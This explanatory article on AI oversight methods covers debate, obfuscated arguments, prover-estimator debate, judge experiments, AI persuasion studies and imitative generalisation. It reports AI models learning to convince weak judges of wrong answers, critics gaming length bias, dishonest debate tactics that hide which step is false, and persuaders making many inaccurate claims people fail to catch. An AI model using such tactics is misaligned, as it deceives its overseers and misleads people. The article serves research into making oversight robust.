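Geoffrey Irving and colleagues developed the two-expert scheme into a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner, and developers train the model to win. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a single point.

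Suppose Alice claims that eight invoices total €1,050, when the true total is €950. Bob has read the invoices, and the judge hasn't.

1. Alice splits her claim in two: the first four invoices come to €550 and the last four to €500. Bob disputes the €500.
2. Alice says that the fifth and sixth come to €150, and the seventh and eighth to €350. Bob disputes the €350.
3. Alice says that the seventh is for €110 and the eighth for €240. Bob disputes the €240.
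4. The judge opens the eighth invoice, sees €140, and declares Bob the winner.

The judge did three additions and read one invoice. With 1,024 invoices, the judge would need to do only ten additions and read one invoice, because each step halves the number of invoices in dispute. If Alice's figures had all been right, Bob would have lost whichever figure he disputed.

This works because if the total is wrong, the sum of at least one half must be wrong, and Bob knew which half it was. If he had disputed the first four invoices, Alice's false total would have gone undetected. Elizabeth Barnes made this point in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, saying that a transcript is convincing only if one assumes that the debaters found the best objections. The judge must also be able to recognise the mistake in the last disputed point. Anyone can read €140 on an invoice, but a judge can't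 tell whether people who recently changed jobs miss more payments just by reading that claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a favourable case from programming. A reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

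### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano had people who knew physics debate in front of judges who didn't. They found several dishonest tactics that new rules could prevent. One debater, for example, used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus an air bubble in another. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the model saved before the later arguments were made, so its answer couldn't be chosen to suit them.

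They found no rule against what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. One of their examples, slightly adapted here, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Alice claims the number is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none from X up to the square root of RSA-2048. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing more about the factors than anyone has published. He can prove by another method that the number isn't prime, but Alice can reply that his proof also contains a mistake she can't locate.

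Barnes and Christiano doubt this particular trick would work, because a judge could see that mistakes in a short proof are easier to find than factors of a huge number. But they thought they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, and those were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes later told Filan that they had not firmly shown this by experiment.

A judge who checks steps at random will probably miss a single mistake in a long argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. An argument of the same length that fails only if at least 100 steps are wrong is much easier to verify, because if it does fail, 29 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small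 or robust in this way, and that many important decisions have no such argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that obfuscation gives Alice no advantage. Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's steps, and Alice must pick a probability that he got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins. They prove that an honest Bob can then beat a dishonest Alice on average without much more computation than she uses. But true arguments also lose if slight changes in the probabilities of their steps would change the conclusion. The first version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

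### Experiments with human and model judges

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

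In their own experiments, they had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, with three turns of up to 100 words each. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer out of two.

| Judge | What the judge read | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
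| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by majority vote | Debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judgement. Accuracy rose by 16 points, which is statistically significant, but it started below chance, so random guessing would also have raised it, to about 50 per cent. The percentages work out to 53 right answers out of 92 after the debate, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in 11. The result for groups is more encouraging, although it partly reuses the same judgements. People's confidence was also informative. Across the debate and group experiments, judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time.

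A model that judges arguments may need to check them as well as read them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable, so the gain didn't come from following a dispute down a tree, which is the method in the invoice example.

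A judge's mistakes matter more during training, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge will learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent, then fell as it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

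Those gains depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticism. Kenton and colleagues also told the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. Their result is therefore evidence about answers, and a model could have stayed as accurate while its written arguments got worse.

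### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used tricks such as jargon, fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so the figure may overstate the effect of such tricks in general.

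*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone taking advice from an AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. A list of the features that led a model to predict that a defendant will reoffend doesn't let anyone verify the prediction, even if the list is perfectly faithful to the model. Fok and Weld think that most decisions are more like predicting reoffending than solving a maze.

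The experiments on debate fit this theory fairly well. Elasky and colleagues' judges benefited when they checked the critic's claims, and a counterexample to a program is easy to check. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. By contrast, Carro and colleagues' human judges gained nothing from a single adviser on subjects they couldn't check.

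A persuasive system can also make more claims than anyone could verify. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, AI models and people tried to persuade members of the public about British policies. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them former world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours.

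Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, so checking every claim would have left little more than 20 seconds for each.

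People didn't notice when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiments don't measure how often AI leads people to a false conclusion. Nobody argued the other side, and an equally capable opponent might have exposed the false claims. Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect the judge of a debate, who decides immediately after reading.

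### Predicting what people would accept

In a proposal called argument networks, an AI breaks its argument into small steps, each of which a person could assess without seeing the rest. So that people don't have to read every step, a second program, trained on real assessments, predicts whether they would agree with each one and how confident they would be. A scoring function combines these predictions, perhaps giving more weight to people who are hard to fool.

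Developers can test the scoring function by asking the AI for the best network supporting a claim and the best one opposing it. If both get high scores, the AI can make people agree with anything, and nobody should trust the scores.

The main objection is that people can agree on something false. Medical students once learned that bacteria eat glucose, and would have approved that step in any argument. The network arguing for the false claim would have scored high and the one arguing against it low, so the test would not have detected the error.

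People who judge each step separately can accept a bad argument even when their beliefs are reasonable. Someone asked only whether birds generally fly would say yes, not knowing that the argument was about a penguin. The proposal calls for steps that hold without the rest of the argument, with any uncertainty stated. This seems more achievable in mathematics than in lending or medicine.

The predictions also need testing against real people. But developers may not want to show people the most manipulative arguments, where wrong predictions would do the most harm.

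### Writing down what the data taught the model

Learned rules are hard to verify through debate. Barnes explained to Filan that a model may rely on a heuristic simply because it worked throughout training. The model could say so in a debate, but the judge would have to go back through the training data to check, and the debaters wouldn't remember how well the heuristic had worked on each part of the data.

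Christiano's proposal for this problem is imitative generalisation, or learning the prior, which Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. It turns what the data teach into a text that people can read and use:

1. A program searches for a hypothesis z, written in a form that people can understand.
2. People judge how plausible z is, without looking at the data. They also use z to predict the known outcomes.
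3. The program keeps the z with the highest score.
4. People use that z to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate their judgements so that they don't have to do them all.

If x₁, x₂ and so on are the past cases and y₁, y₂ and so on are their outcomes, the score is:

score(z) = log P(z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, z) + log P(y₂ | x₂, z) + …

The first term is the plausibility of z, and the others measure how well people predict the outcomes when they use it.

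For example, suppose a hospital has 100 chest X-rays and knows which patients had pneumonia. It used a portable scanner for its sickest patients, so two hypotheses fit the data well:

- **Scanner:** Patients whose X-rays came from the portable scanner have pneumonia.
- **Patches:** Patients with white patches in their lungs have pneumonia.

The scanner hypothesis is right for 95 patients and the patches hypothesis for 94. If people using either hypothesis assign a probability of 0.9 to the answer it gives, the extra correct case makes the data 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely under the scanner hypothesis. But if people consider the patches hypothesis 100 times as plausible before seeing the data, it ends up about 11 times as probable as the scanner hypothesis. An ordinary network doesn't have this information about plausibility and could easily learn to rely on the scanner.

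Greater plausibility can't make up for a much worse fit to the data. If the scanner hypothesis had been right for 97 patients, the data would have favoured it by a factor of 9³ = 729, enough to outweigh its lower plausibility. The best hypothesis would include both that white patches are a sign of pneumonia and that this hospital used the portable scanner for its sickest patients. It could predict the old cases at least as well as the scanner hypothesis, and people using it would know to ignore the portable scanner at a hospital that uses it for everyone.

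This addresses learned rules directly, because the rule is written down and people use it to reach the answers. If developers only rewarded a model for accurate predictions and plausible explanations, the explanations could be unrelated to the predictions. The model in step 4 is still a neural network, but it is meant to reproduce human judgements, so people can test it by judging a sample of the new cases themselves.

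Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A hypothesis that contained everything a large model had learned would be far too long for anyone to read. People would need AI assistants to help them assess it, and would then have to judge the assistants' arguments. They also could not divide the text among themselves and rate each part separately, because two parts that seem plausible individually might be absurd together.

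People also can't judge the plausibility of an idea they don't understand. If the most accurate sign of pneumonia were a texture that no radiologist had ever noticed, the hypothesis could describe it and radiologists could perhaps learn to see it. But they would have no opinion about whether it should indicate pneumonia at another hospital, and they could find out only by checking new cases.
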